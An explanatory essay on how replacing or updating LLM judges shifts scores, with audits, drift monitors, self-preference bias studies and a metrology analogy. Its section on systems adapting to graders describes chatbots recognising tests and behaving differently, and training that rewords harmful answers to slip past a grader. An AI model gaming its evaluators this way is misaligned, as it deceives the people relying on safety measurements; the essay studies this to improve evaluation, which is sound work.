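When both versions of the judge marked the same 20 essays, a simple statistical test had at least an 86% chance of detecting each of the four largest shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. On average, correcting each version with 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the false 133-point drop, and the remaining error was within 13 points in either direction in 95% of cases.

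The correction improved the scores of individual essays much less. Across all the judges, the typical difference from the human score fell only from 191 points to 160. A school could use the corrected scores to track its average over the years, but they would still be a poor basis for passing or failing a pupil.

The supplier withdrew Sonnet 4 during the study, after the model had marked the Portuguese essays but before it had marked a second set in English. An evaluator who delays comparing two versions of a judge model may lose access to the old one, just as a laboratory can't test a new reagent against an old one it has used up.

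### Three ways a judge can change

Replacing a judge model can change more than the average score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied three pairs of judges: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2. The weights of these models are public, so no supplier could alter them during the experiment.

The judges scored 348 research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences, for which the researchers had the original reviewers' ratings. Of these, 48 served as anchors: 12 clean proposals, 12 with known flaws and 24 ordinary ones. The other 300 formed a pool representing the material a judge would score in use. Zhang and Yang fixed their main analyses in advance.

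They describe a judge with a short formula:

s = g(w·z + b)

Here z lists the judge's assessments of a proposal, such as its soundness and novelty. The weights w determine how much each assessment counts toward a total, and the constant b raises or lowers that total. The function g turns the total into the score s, and a higher total always gives a higher score.

Suppose a judge rates proposal A at 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B at 5 and 8. The old version of the judge weights soundness at 0.7 and novelty at 0.3, so A gets 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8. The table shows how these invented scores can change in a new version.

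| Judge | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Origin shifts: b rises by 0.5 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Order changes: weights become 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Resolution is lost: g becomes nearly flat | 7 | 7 |

If only the origin shifts, subtracting 0.5 restores the old scores. If the weights change, no formula based on the old score alone can predict the new one, because two proposals that both had a 6 may now get a 4 and an 8. If g is flat, the score contains almost no information to correct.

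Nobody can observe z or w directly in a language model, so Zhang and Yang infer the type of change from its effects on the scores.

### What happened to Qwen, Gemma and Mistral

The shifts below are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Rank agreement is Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two judges put all the proposals in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The last two columns refer to the pool.

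| Version change | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Rank agreement | Turnover in top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Qwen, the simplest case, became more lenient by about the same amount on both sets, so Zhang and Yang class the change mainly as a shift in origin.

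Gemma's average shift across the pool was small (0.11 SD, with an interval that includes zero) because larger shifts in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of the pool that human reviewers had rated lowest, 0.20 SD more lenient on the middle third, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the highest-rated third.

The new Gemma was also a better judge. Its scores correlated with the reviewers' ratings of soundness at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An evaluator might well want to switch to it, but the new scores couldn't be compared with last year's.

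The new Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal and the program could read all of its scores. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the clean ones, so the failure was in converting its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread. The same version used the scale normally on 48 code-review tasks, so an evaluator who tested it only on code would not have seen the problem with proposals.

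Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise. When the same version of Qwen scored the pool twice, 24% to 29% of its top group changed, so the new version accounts for only about 12 of the 37 percentage points. Zhang and Yang attribute 35 points to the version change for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. These figures imply total turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, which doesn't match the table, probably because the two analyses broke ties differently. When nearly all the proposals have the same score, the tie-breaking rule determines most of the top 30%.

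Changing suppliers was usually even more disruptive. When Zhang and Yang treated a judge from another model family as the replacement, turnover was between 40% and 77%.

### Why one correction for all scores wasn't enough

A newer judge might give different scores because it knows more about the subject. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same neutral facts about each proposal. The gap between versions narrowed by only 0.06 SD, which is within the range of chance, and irrelevant facts had at least as much effect as relevant ones. The facts covered only about 5% of the problems that reviewers had identified, so evidence written by experts might narrow the gap more.

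They then tried to correct the scores with a straight line fitted to 24 anchors. For Gemma, the fit was:

new score = 2.5 × old score − 11.67

A proposal with an old score of 8 would get 8.3, which is plausible, but one with an old score of 5 would get 0.8. The old Gemma had scored every anchor between 6 and 8, so the anchors barely constrained the slope. On other proposals, the correction widened the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 SD. For Qwen, it overshot, turning a gap of 0.18 SD into one of 0.20 SD in the opposite direction.

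The anchors were only part of the problem. A line fitted to 80 proposals picked at random from the pool typically removed 81% of Qwen's average gap but only 25% of Gemma's. Even a line fitted to the whole pool reduced the scatter in individual proposals' gaps by less than 8%. This makes sense for Gemma, because the right correction depends on a proposal's quality, which the old scores measured poorly.

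The evidence that a new version really reorders proposals is much weaker for Qwen than for Gemma. When Zhang and Yang measured each proposal's gap twice, the two sets of gaps correlated at 0.81 for Gemma but only 0.25 for Qwen. About three-quarters of the variance in Qwen's gaps was therefore random, and no correction could have removed it.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Zhang and Yang propose an audit that an evaluator can run before the new judge scores anything important. The old and new versions of the judge each score the anchors several times, which takes about 200 calls in total. The evaluator then asks three questions in order.

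| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge lost resolution? | More than half of its scores have the same value, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Withhold it |
| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself | Rescore the old items, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the origin shifted? | The versions disagree on whether to accept more than 10% of the anchors | Calibrate |

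"Calibrate" here means converting the old judge's scores into the ones the new judge would give. This makes the two sets of scores comparable, like the formula linking the two HbA1c scales, but it can't show which judge is closer to the truth.

The audit's thresholds were set after most of the data had been seen, so they needed a fresh test. For that test, the audit was run on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, with a score of 6 or more counting as acceptance. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter, and the two versions disagreed about whether to accept 12.5% of proposals. GPT-5.5 still separated clean from flawed proposals well, so the audit recommended calibration.

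Zhang and Yang then had both versions score 220 proposals from the pool. GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter, and the two versions' acceptance decisions differed for 33% of the proposals. After Zhang and Yang converted the old scores with a formula fitted to the anchors, that share fell to 19%.

This test left out the audit's second question. On the anchors, rank agreement was 0.85 between the two GPT versions and about 0.9 for each version with itself. By the rule in the table, the evaluator should have rescored the old items instead of converting their scores. The three open-weight pairs also fail this check, so an evaluator who followed the table literally would not have reached the third question for any of the four pairs. This may matter little to a developer who has stored the answers, because running the new judge on them takes only computing time. Conversion is mainly useful when the answers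 are gone.

### Anchors that shift differently from the pool

The anchors overstated the shift for Gemma and understated it for GPT. A laboratory would suspect a lack of commutability, as with the creatinine controls that barely moved while patients' results rose by a third. Zhang and Yang don't make this comparison, and there are simpler explanations for the gap.

Chance may explain the difference between the anchors and the pool, at least for Gemma, where the intervals for the two sets overlap. They don't overlap for GPT. The units may also contribute, because Zhang and Yang divided each shift by the spread of scores in its own set. If the pool's scores were closer together than the anchors', the same shift in points would look larger in the pool. Half of the anchors were also deliberately clean or flawed, so fewer of them may have been near the limit of 6, where a small shift changes the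 decision.

The average shift also depends on the mix of weak and strong proposals, because Gemma became stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work. Two sets with different mixes will therefore show different average shifts, even if every anchor is scored like a real proposal of the same quality. A proper test of commutability would compare anchors with pool proposals that reviewers had rated equally.

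Whatever the cause, an evaluator who relied on the anchors alone would have expected about a third as much disagreement as GPT-5.5 produced on the pool. Just as EP26 relies on patient samples, an evaluator could draw some anchors at random from recent real answers. The rest would need to include clearly flawed answers, because the audit uses them to check the judge's resolution and a small random set may contain none.

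### Accuracy can stay the same while verdicts change

Other researchers have compared judge versions by how often they agree with human labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax in this way. On three of its four datasets, the judge chose the better of two answers. Only moving from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size clearly improved accuracy, for example from 46% to 62% on a dataset of deliberately tricky comparisons. None of the MiniMax releases differed significantly from the one before.

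The test can't establish that one MiniMax release is interchangeable with the next, because it only compares the number of verdicts that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. Suppose 40 of the 419 tricky comparisons went each way. Accuracy would be the same and the test would find no difference, although nearly a fifth of the verdicts had changed. If most of those changes favoured one company's chatbot, its ranking would rise.

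Verdicts can also change without a new release. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the newest MiniMax judge changed its choice in 14.7% of cases.

They also found that accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points when a weak judge debated with a strong one. However, their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. They don't treat the gain as a clean estimate of debate's effect, and they recommend that evaluators log every raw response and parsing failure. The same precaution applies when a judge is replaced, since the old parser may misread a new version's verdicts if they are worded differently.

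An evaluator could try to avoid these problems by keeping the old judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined how well that works when the models under test improve. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from two answers to a hard maths problem, using answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. They then tested them on answers from stronger models that solved 42% to 50%.

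Every judge was less accurate on the newer answers. Retraining on such answers raised accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points, so at least part of the loss came from outdated training. The retrained judges did about as well as the originals on the old answers, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they can replace the originals with little loss. But as with MiniMax, similar accuracy doesn't guarantee the same verdicts. These were fairly small models trained for one task, and large general-purpose judges may lose accuracy more slowly. Even so, a frozen judge is a stable instrument only for the kinds of answers it can still judge accurately.

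### Graders in safety tests

*Jev-as-a-Reward* describes the closest safety equivalent of a lot check. Jev is a commercial judge that returns a probability that an answer is harmful. When its supplier moved from version 1.13.0 to 1.14.0, the researchers rescored all 4,324 stored test items, which cost $0.14. The two versions gave the same verdict on 98.2% to 99.3% of the items, depending on the dataset. On one dataset with 267 harmful answers, the old version confidently rated 30 as safe, and the new version 29.

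The researchers also kept their cut-off of 0.93, the confidence above which they accept Jev's verdict without a second opinion. They had chosen it as the lowest value at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled items were right. Applying the same rule to the new version would have lowered it to 0.86, but only because of one or two items, and the old cut-off still met the requirement, with 97.3% of confident verdicts correct. In metrological terms, they verified the setting and did not adjust it in response to noise. *Jev-as-a-Reward* recommends repeating the whole validation, including a human audit, when the judge is replaced with a different one rather than updated.

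This was a mild version change, and one harmless update is weak evidence that the next will be harmless. Even when agreement is high, the verdicts that changed may have mostly moved in one direction, so an evaluator should also report how many changed in each direction.

Changing a judge's prompt can move scores more than replacing the judge model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used one judge, Claude Sonnet, with 12 prompts. Depending on the prompt, the judge marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful. Across six chatbots, rewording the prompt while keeping its structure and framing moved the harm rate by an average of 10.8 percentage points, more than three times the rise from 6% to 9% in the developer's example.

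Developers often rewrite the rubric when they switch to a new judge, since the old wording may not suit it. If they change both at once, they can't tell which change caused the score to change. The laboratory in Nanjing found its faulty reagent by swapping the two reagents one at a time, and a developer can likewise change the judge and the rubric separately.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed chatbot

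A supplier may update a judge model without notice while a company is using it to monitor a chatbot. If the scores then fall, the company has to work out whether the chatbot got worse or the judge got stricter. Hospital laboratories face the same problem when the median of their patients' results shifts, because either the patients or the instrument may have changed.

To detect changes in the judge, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a set of answers, called anchors, that people have already scored. While the judge scores the chatbot's new answers, a monitor regularly gives it one of these anchors to score. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a worse chatbot can't affect them. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchors changes, the judge must have changed.

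Some anchors will score higher or lower by chance, so the monitor needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. Li uses a betting scheme. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become harsher. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by:

1 + λ × (q − g)

Here g is the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and q is the average gap before monitoring began. The size of the bet is λ, which the monitor sets using only earlier anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so the multiplier averages 1 and the stake doesn't grow on average. A theorem by Jean Ville then guarantees that the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

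Suppose the judge becomes stricter and g falls from 0.50 to 0.44. With λ at 1, the stake grows by about 6% per anchor and reaches 100 after roughly 80 anchors, ignoring random scatter. A second bet tests whether the judge has become more lenient. Five scoring criteria with two bets each make ten bets, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 10%.

The guarantee holds however often the company checks the result, which isn't true of ordinary statistical tests. Li compared the scheme with the common practice of repeating a test with a 5% error rate after every new anchor. In simulated runs where nothing changed, the repeated test raised a false alarm 75% of the time, while the betting scheme did so in 2 of 60 runs.

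A stricter judge may also trigger the main alarm, which is meant to detect a worse chatbot, so the monitor needs a second rule. If the anchor alarm goes off before the main alarm, or within a set number of answers after it, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the chatbot.

Li tried this on two real changes, with 200 anchors and one anchor for every five ordinary answers. The first was a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly more lenient judge. The monitor raised the anchor alarm in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 anchors, used a quarter as often, it raised the alarm in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. It never attributed the change to the chatbot when only the judge had changed, but this was an easy test because the main alarm responds only to falling scores, and a more lenient judge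 raises them.

The second change, a stricter prompt, was harder because it made the scores fall. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the monitor correctly flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. The chatbot had also become worse in half of the runs, but the monitor still flagged only the judge because Li treats the main alarm as unreliable once the judge has changed. The company would have to recalibrate the judge before it could tell whether the chatbot had become worse.

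The monitor is also slow. On chatbot answers, the anchor alarm typically came 370 answers after the switch to the stricter prompt and 498 after the switch to the more lenient model. Because the monitor pools all topics, it could easily miss a judge that had become stricter only on medical questions. If people's idea of a good answer changes, the old human scores become a poor reference and someone has to redo the scoring.

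The monitor also tracks only the average gap on each criterion. A change like Gemma's, stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work, could leave that average almost unchanged, and the stake might never grow. Companies using the monitor should therefore also rescore the whole anchor set from time to time and compare the verdicts item by item.

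## Where the measurement analogy fails for learned graders

Rescoring stored answers, recalibrating and monitoring with anchors all come from laboratory practice. They work for learned graders only if graders resemble balances and blood analysers in the ways that matter. The argument that they do has five premises:

1. Someone has defined the measurand separately from the grader.
2. The grader's verdicts on a few hundred reference answers show how it will behave on all the others.
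3. The grader's errors have nothing to do with which system it is grading.
4. The system under test doesn't change in response to the grader.
5. A grader whose verdicts match the reference labels measures the right thing.

If all five hold, an evaluator who calibrates the grader and recalibrates it after every change gets harm rates that are comparable over time and mean what they appear to mean.

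The premises of the measurement analogy are close to true for a balance weighing a gold bar, but each is open to doubt for a judge model. The bar has a mass before anyone weighs it. A balance that reads correctly at 50 g and 200 g will almost certainly read correctly at 100 g. Its errors don't depend on which refinery made the bar, and the bar's mass doesn't change when it is being inspected. A balance that agrees with the reference weights is measuring mass.

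### If harm is whatever the rubric says

A sceptic could argue that a grader has no true value to measure. People do get hurt, but whether a textbook fact in a chatbot's answer counts as "harmful" depends on the rubric and on who applies it.

Engineers have measured hardness, a similar quantity, for about a century. To test the hardness of steel, a Rockwell machine presses a hard tip into the metal with a small force and then a larger one, and converts the depth of the dent into a number. Hardness is not a fundamental property of a material, as Low, Germak and Herrmann (2010) explain in *Traceability of Industrial Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop Hardness Measurements*. Engineers can measure it only by following the test method, and they have no independent way to check the result.

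Hardness results can still be traceable. A laboratory can calibrate the properties and parts of its machine that affect the result, such as the forces, the depth gauge and the tip, against the SI, or it can test the whole machine on metal blocks whose hardness was measured on a better machine. The definitions at the top of the traceability chain come from an international working group set up in 1999, which by 2010 had defined only the Rockwell C scale.

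A measurand can depend on a method and still support traceability, provided the method doesn't depend on one particular machine. A developer who defines harm as "whatever judge version 4.1 flags under this rubric" breaks that condition, and the measurand is lost when the supplier withdraws version 4.1. The developer could instead define harm as the majority verdict of three experts with stated training who follow a stated rubric. The judge is then an instrument for estimating the panel's verdict, and its estimates can be wrong.

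I think this reply works, but it leaves a lot of definitional uncertainty, because nobody can specify a panel of three experts as precisely as a steel tip. The panel's verdict is also only an indicator of harm. A manufacturer wants to know whether a gear will wear out, and measuring hardness helps because engineers have studied how hardness relates to wear. There is much less evidence on how flagged answers relate to people getting hurt.

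### From a few reference answers to all the others

According to Low and colleagues, a hardness machine that reads correctly on one reference block may be wrong on another material or at another hardness level, so the standards require several kinds of block. Errors can also cancel out. A machine with a slightly wrong force and a slightly worn tip might read correctly on the block and wrongly elsewhere. Calibrating the parts separately would expose this. The problem is worse for graders because a judge model has no parts that anyone could calibrate that way, so evaluators have only the equivalent of the blocks.

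A hardness machine responds to a short list of physical quantities, but a grader may respond to topic, length, language, tone, layout and things nobody has thought of. The new version of Gemma, for instance, was stricter on weak research proposals and more lenient on strong ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) discusses a study of models that judged toxicity in 60 language varieties. The models agreed with each other more than with people, and there were systematic gaps between groups of dialects. A grader calibrated on standard American English could therefore have quite different error rates for text in other dialects.

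Chemists call a similar problem a matrix effect, in which the rest of the sample changes the reading for the substance being measured. This probably affected some patients' creatinine results in Nanjing. One remedy is to calibrate with samples like the ones to be measured, such as salt water for tests on seawater. Evaluators can likewise divide answers into strata, such as short medical answers in Spanish, and calibrate the grader for each. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* has a stratified version of its method for this purpose, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing and calibrating judges separately for each domain and metric.

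Labelling a reference set for every stratum would be expensive. Five topics, four languages and three kinds of answer make 60 strata. The reference set of 1,000 answers in the earlier example took 150 hours to label, so 60 sets of that size would take 9,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over the strata would leave about three harmful ones in each, far too few to estimate sensitivity. Human labels are already much more expensive than model scores. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), scoring by judge models cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation.

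Strata also cover only the features someone thought to include, and 20 yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations. A labelled random sample of the chatbot's actual answers avoids this problem when estimating an overall rate, because it contains every feature in roughly the right proportion. However, the correction applies only to that chatbot.

### Graders related to the chatbot

A refinery doesn't usually build the balance that weighs its gold, but an AI judge and the chatbot it grades may come from the same company, learn from overlapping text, or learn from each other's output. The simplest way to test whether this affects the grades is to have models grade their own output.

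In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, shown in random order and without model names. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the other seven models and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer fifth on average and its own model ranked it third, the difference is 2.

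Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. A model's answers got an average place of about 3.4 from the model itself and 4.7 from the others. Differences in quality can't explain this, because all the judges ranked the same answers. Random ranking can't either, because it would put every answer at 4.5 on average, including the judge's own. The effect persisted without a rubric and shrank only slightly when the judges saw which model had written each answer. It was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients.

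Some earlier evidence that LLM judges prefer their own answers was weaker than it looked. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that can't solve a problem may also be unsure when judging answers to it, and so may pick its own wrong answer by chance. The paper compares how often judges chose their own inferior answers with how often they chose another model's inferior answers to the same questions. With this comparison, about half of the earlier results it re-examined were no longer significant. In one test, Qwen 2.5 7B chose its own inferior answers 30% of the time, 6.5 percentage points less often than it chose other models'. In another, Gemma 2 9B chose its own 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more often than it chose other models', so the preference remains in some cases.

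Writing style may account for much of the remaining self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), judges scored models' selections instead of generated text, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't see which model had made each selection. But judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, whichever model had made them.

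Judges also favor other models from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare pairs of answers from those families, though no judge saw its own answers. They measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers, because comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would mix bias with quality.

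| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference, in points | Obvious measure, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own model families equally, but the obvious measure makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to that judge, token by token. Adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues don't claim this proves that predictability causes the effect.

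A chatbot can pick up a judge's habits from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers written by larger models, then used the larger models as judges. Their score compares the win rate a student gets from its related judge, the model that wrote its training answers, with the average of its win rates from two judges. The score is the difference as a percentage of that average. If the related judge gives the student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50%. The related judge's rate is 10 percentage points higher, so the score is 20%.

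With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as judges, the score was 23.6% when each had also written the training answers for one of the students. It fell to 8.9% when the judge was closely related to the model that wrote the answers, and to 2.8% when it was more distantly related. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as judges, it was about zero. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is related to a student wouldn't help. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so an outside evaluator may not know about the relationship either.

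### Covariance, and when it doesn't help

When measurement errors are correlated, a laboratory adds covariance terms to its uncertainty calculation. This doesn't correct for a learned grader that favours one chatbot, because covariance terms change the width of the uncertainty interval, while favouritism shifts the result in one direction. The evaluator has to estimate that shift and subtract it. Using the same grader to compare two chatbots may cancel a bias that applies to both, such as a tendency to flag medical questions, but not a preference for one of them.

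To estimate the shift, evaluators need expert labels for each combination of judge and chatbot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this after finding that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to it.

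Covariance is more useful when an evaluator asks several judges and counts their votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

A panel of n judges is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the average correlation between their errors. The study's main panel had ten judges with an r of 0.206, so it was worth 10 / 2.85, or about 3.5 independent judges. Ignoring the correlation can change a conclusion. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, one system was significantly better only if every vote counted as independent.

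Three stronger judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker judges can provide more independent information without improving the verdicts. A mixed panel of 11 was worth 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three stronger judges alone.

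Part of that 0.56 may come from mistakes in the labels. If 4% of the labels were wrong and three judges each made independent errors on 5% of the items, each judge would seem about 91% accurate and their errors would seem correlated at 0.40. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed the result for their ten weaker judges, but very accurate judges make so few real errors that bad labels matter much more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of judge. It lists disagreement among human raters, shared training and overly literal reading as possible causes, but its data can't separate them.

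Evaluators can therefore estimate the covariance, but only roughly. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that agreement alone can't show whether models are independent, so evaluators need trusted labels here too. Even with 400 labelled comparisons, the interval for the three strong judges ran from 0.42 to 0.68, because each made only about 30 errors.

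### Systems that adapt to the grader

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Even perfectly calibrated laboratory instruments could therefore give a misleading picture of the cars' emissions on the road.

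Chatbots can adapt to their tests even when nobody intends to cheat. Developers often train a model to score well with a grader, and this training rewards answers the grader approves by mistake as well as those it approves correctly. Some models can also recognise signs that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are harmful and the grader catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the chatbot until harmless answers have replaced those 90. The grader misses all ten remaining harmful answers and still flags about 20 harmless ones. Correcting that count with the grader's error rates from before training gives a harm rate of about zero, but the true rate is 1%. If the chatbot had instead learned to reword the 90 answers so that the grader missed them, the corrected rate would also be about zero, but the true rate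 would still be 10%.

Recalibrating on the old reference set wouldn't reveal either problem, because the grader hasn't changed. The developer has to calibrate it on human-labeled answers from the newly trained chatbot. The developer should also evaluate the chatbot with a different grader from the one used in training, although this helps less if the two graders make the same mistakes.

It isn't clear how quickly such adaptation happens. Zhang and Yang note earlier work in which systems exploited imperfect graders. In their own test, six rounds of revision produced no moderate or large gain specific to one judge. But six rounds is far fewer than in a training run, and a test for judge-specific gains could have missed weaknesses that all judges share.

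Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and the European Union has since added road tests to its approval procedure. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is to have people label a random sample of answers from real use, where there is no test to recognise. Privacy limits who may read those conversations, and detecting rare harms requires a very large sample. I'd still trust a modest sample from real use over a much larger test that the chatbot may have adapted to.

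### Agreement with the reference isn't validity

A learned grader can give highly repeatable verdicts and still be biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found examples of this among 21 judge models from nine providers, which gave about 541,000 verdicts in all. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when it compared pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders, answers in one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and had a smaller bias of the same kind.

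Agreement with human labels is better evidence than repeatability, but the result depends on which labels and statistic are used. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and a one-in-three chance of agreeing by luck, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them. Llama 3.3 70B's rank by kappa also changed with the benchmark, from fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct.

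A grader can also agree with the reference for the wrong reasons. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that surface features of the text alone, such as length, correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in each of five public datasets. A judge could achieve part of its agreement in the same way.

Another test had seven judges decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, an edit might change "the drug may lower blood pressure in older men" to "the drug may lower blood pressure in adults", which covers more people, or to "the drug lowers blood pressure in older men", which is more certain. Other edits changed only the style. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should matter. They noticed wider claims more often than more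 certain ones. The 31.9% doesn't carry over to safety graders, because they judge harm rather than scientific overclaiming, but I know of no reason to assume they would do much better.

Laboratories have a good reply to this objection because they have never relied only on agreement with a reference. Early HbA1c tests gave repeatable results even though they also measured other substances. Chemists look for this kind of fault by adding a suspected interfering substance to a sample and checking whether the reading changes. An evaluator can do the same with pairs of answers that are identical except that one contains a usable harmful detail. A good grader should give the two answers different verdicts, but keep its verdict when only the tone or layout changes.

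These pairs test whether the grader responds to harm as the developer has defined it. They can't show that the definition is sensible, and laboratory metrology offers little help with that question.

### The alternative from exams and social science

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025), the source of the four-level framework described earlier, argues that evaluators should learn from the decades social scientists have spent measuring things like ideology and democracy. Its example is text that demeans social groups. An evaluator first chooses the groups, then looks for language patterns that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as comparing people to animals, and only then decides how to count those patterns.

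Writing the definition down before building the grader lets other people object to it. Someone with a disability might point out that the list leaves out a patronising use of "inspirational", even if they could never have found that gap by inspecting a classifier. Wallach and colleagues then propose seven ways to question a measurement. Applied to the developer's harm rate, they might look like this:

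| Kind of validity | A question about the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and rubric look reasonable to outsiders? |
| Content | Does the definition leave out a kind of harm, such as encouraging an eating disorder? |
| Convergent | Does another well-tested method give similar verdicts? |
| Discriminant | Do the verdicts differ from a score for mere rudeness? |
| Hypothesis | Are answers to openly malicious requests harmful more often, as one would expect? |
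| Predictive | Do the verdicts predict something outside the test, such as complaints from users? |
| Consequential | Does lowering the rate make the chatbot refuse harmless medical questions? |

Wallach and colleagues argue that checking a grader against labelled answers is only a small part of validating it, and I agree. A grader could be well calibrated to labels based on a definition of harm that leaves out half the harm a developer's chatbot does.

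Educational testing also has tools for the more practical problem of replacing an instrument. The Rasch models described earlier separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work. Exam boards can't reuse last year's whole paper, so they repeat a few unpublished questions in the new one to compare results between the two. If this year's pupils average 62 marks and last year's averaged 55, but both groups did equally well on the repeated questions, the new paper is probably about 7 marks easier.

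Test makers call this adjustment equating. The two exam papers must test the same ability and be about equally reliable, and the conversion should be the same for different groups of pupils. Otherwise, a conversion table gives only a rough correspondence. The two versions of Gemma clearly didn't meet these conditions, because the new one was a much better judge, so an exam board would have expected a single conversion formula to work badly.

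### Where the exam model has trouble with judges

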